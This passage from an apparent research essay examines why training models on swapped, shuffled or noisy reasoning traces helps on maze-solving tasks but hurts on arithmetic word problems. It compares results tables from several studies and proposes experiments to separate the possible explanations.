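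The swapped trace may instead help by teaching general facts about mazes. A model trained from scratch has to learn that cell (4,7) is next to (4,8), and every search contains hundreds of examples of neighboring cells, whichever maze it comes from. Wilson mazes also share a layout in which rooms lie on every second cell, in one of two positions, so a search of one maze passes through many cells that are open in another. Plans alone contain far less of this information.

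Alternatively, the trace may just add computation. While the model writes thousands of tokens about another maze, it could be working on the real one in its internal activations, as some models do with filler tokens.

Qwen3-8B's results favor the first explanation. The model could presumably already use coordinates before fine-tuning, so the general facts in swapped traces would have added little, and the traces did not help it. Extra computation should still have helped on the depth-first mazes, where training on answers alone left a fifth of the problems unsolved.

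Neither explanation accounts for swapped traces doing better than correct ones. A plausible explanation is that correct traces are harder to imitate. To copy A*, a model must get every number right over a very long text, and one mistake can make the rest wrong. A model trained on swapped traces only has to write some plausible search before it attempts the maze. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that writing a true step-by-step account is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

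The error rates fit this. Across all five kinds of maze, the Searchformer-style model wrote malformed traces 31% of the time after training on correct traces and 4% after training on swapped ones. For the Wilson models, the figures were 36% and 10%. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports a related difficulty in models trained on long search traces, which often made different decisions about the same search state depending on the steps that had led to it.

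### Experiments that could decide

Two more models would separate the general facts from the extra computation.

| | Plan written at once | Plan written after a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches little about other searches | Answers only: 10.0% | One identical trace for every maze: untested |
| Training includes many searches | Searches as separate texts: untested | Swapped traces: 83.3% |

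A model trained to write the same trace for every problem gets extra tokens but learns almost nothing about mazes from them. If a model instead sees the searches as separate training texts and answers without writing one, it can learn about mazes but has no extra tokens when it answers. Whichever model scored closer to 83% would suggest the main source of the benefit. A low score for the model with the identical trace would be less conclusive than a high one, because models don't always learn to use extra tokens even when the tokens could help.

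A different test is needed to show whether the model trained on correct traces fails because those traces are hard to imitate. The researchers could give it a perfect A* trace for each test maze and ask only for the plan. If it then solved nearly every maze, its earlier failures must have come from having to write the trace itself.

### The same swap in school arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the swap on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. Two members of the maze team also worked on this paper. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has three more manatees than that number, and the question asks how many organs a salt marsh has in all. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every answer is a number from 0 to 22. A program can check the whole trace, including whether each step uses the right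 quantities.

They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Besides the swap, they also shuffled all the words and numbers in the first part of each trace into one unreadable block and left the rest intact.

| Accuracy by number of operations | Correct traces | First 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
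| 8 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 11 | 100% | 95.1% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20, harder than in training | 83.3% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

The paper emphasizes that the model trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of problems like those in its training set. But the model trained without traces solved 88%, so the swapped traces lowered accuracy. Correct traces raised accuracy to 100%, which makes the retained gain −48%. On the hardest problems, the model trained on swapped traces did barely better than always answering 0, which would be right about 15% of the time. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

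This is strong evidence against the idea that any consistent, well-formed trace is enough to help the model. The swapped arithmetic traces were as consistent as the swapped searches, and they also gave the model extra tokens.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks require different amounts of serial computation. An unfamiliar kind of maze changes the layout of the same grid, while a harder arithmetic problem needs more operations in sequence. This may explain the results on unfamiliar problems, but swapped traces also failed on familiar arithmetic. The form of the answer may also matter. A maze plan is a long series of steps, so the model can keep computing as it writes the plan, but an arithmetic answer is a single number, which the model must work out before writing it.

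Training on shuffled traces gave different results from training on swapped ones. With the first 30% of each trace shuffled, the model kept 68% of the gain on 15-operation problems, even though the checker rejected every trace it wrote. The checker labels a whole trace invalid if any part of it fails. The shuffled part was unreadable but still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were sound.

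The label also exaggerates the faults of the model trained on correct traces, because many of the errors could not have changed the answer. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the model's 2,376 right answers (31.6%) followed an invalid trace, up from 0.5% at 15 operations. Of those 750 traces, 352 were malformed. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but produced the same value, and in 119 a wrong value was later multiplied by zero.

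### Noise in addition traces

Havrilla and Iyer suggest why their model learned addition despite changed digits but failed when errors carried into later steps. A line in an addition trace can usually be predicted from several earlier lines, so if one of them contains a wrong digit, the model can still use the others to predict the right continuation. Once an error enters the calculation, every later line is consistent with it, and the model has nothing correct to compare it with.

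Their other results support this. A model trained on answers alone lacked this protection, and its accuracy fell in proportion to the share of examples whose answers they corrupted. Finding the median of a list was more fragile than addition because its traces leave out the working for some steps, such as dividing by two. Errors that carried forward at a rate above 30% stopped the model from reliably learning that division.

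In a swapped search, by contrast, each line follows correctly from the earlier ones, but the search has no connection with the question. The two experiments still aren't directly comparable, because errors that carry forward usually make the final answer wrong too. Havrilla and Iyer's model therefore trained on wrong answers, while the maze and iGSM models trained only on right ones.

### Swapping only some of the traces

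Mixing irrelevant traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, which would be unexpected if irrelevant traces did no harm. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped traces. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower in between.

| Share of traces swapped | Right plans | After a valid trace | After an invalid trace | Right plans after reinforcement learning |
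|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 41.8% | 91.2% |

The researchers take the dip as evidence that consistency matters more than meaning. A simpler possibility is that the mixed data taught two methods at once, with fewer examples of each. The middle columns, which multiply accuracy by the share of right plans with valid traces, suggest this. With up to half the examples swapped, the model mostly solved mazes after a proper search, but with three quarters swapped, it mostly solved them after an irrelevant one. To test this explanation, one could keep 50,000 correct examples and add swapped ones. If the dip disappeared, the cause would be too few examples rather than the inconsistency.

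Conflict between working from the written steps and working from the question could also play a part. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic modulo 97. In some of the chains, they replaced the middle number (here 18) with a random one. When this noise was rare, the model computed its answer from the written step. With 10% noise in the step and 1% in the question, the model first used the step but later ignored it and worked from the question. In between, its answers were almost random whenever the step and the question disagreed.

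Training on a maze set in which only some traces are swapped might leave a model stuck in a similar phase. But a model can usually detect a swapped trace from its first line, because the search starts in the wrong cell, so it shouldn't stay uncertain for long. Reinforcement learning removed the dip among the three mixtures and reversed their order, with the model trained on the most swapped traces finishing highest.

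Havrilla and Iyer found another U-shape when they deleted lines from every addition trace. Accuracy fell to 60% with three quarters of the lines missing and recovered to 91% with all missing, which amounts to training on answers alone. They suggest that partial deletion does the most harm because no two traces then have the same form.

Both curves rise again because the examples at the far end share another uniform format, from which the model can learn the task. Shuffling the steps within each trace doesn't produce such a format. In iGSM, accuracy on problems of up to 15 operations fell from 83.1% with three quarters of each trace shuffled to 66.6% with all of it shuffled, compared with 87.6% without any trace. Results also worsened steadily as more steps were shuffled in natural-language traces. The U-shape can therefore explain why a mixture of good and irrelevant examples does worse than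 either kind alone, but not why scrambling the steps of every example does harm.
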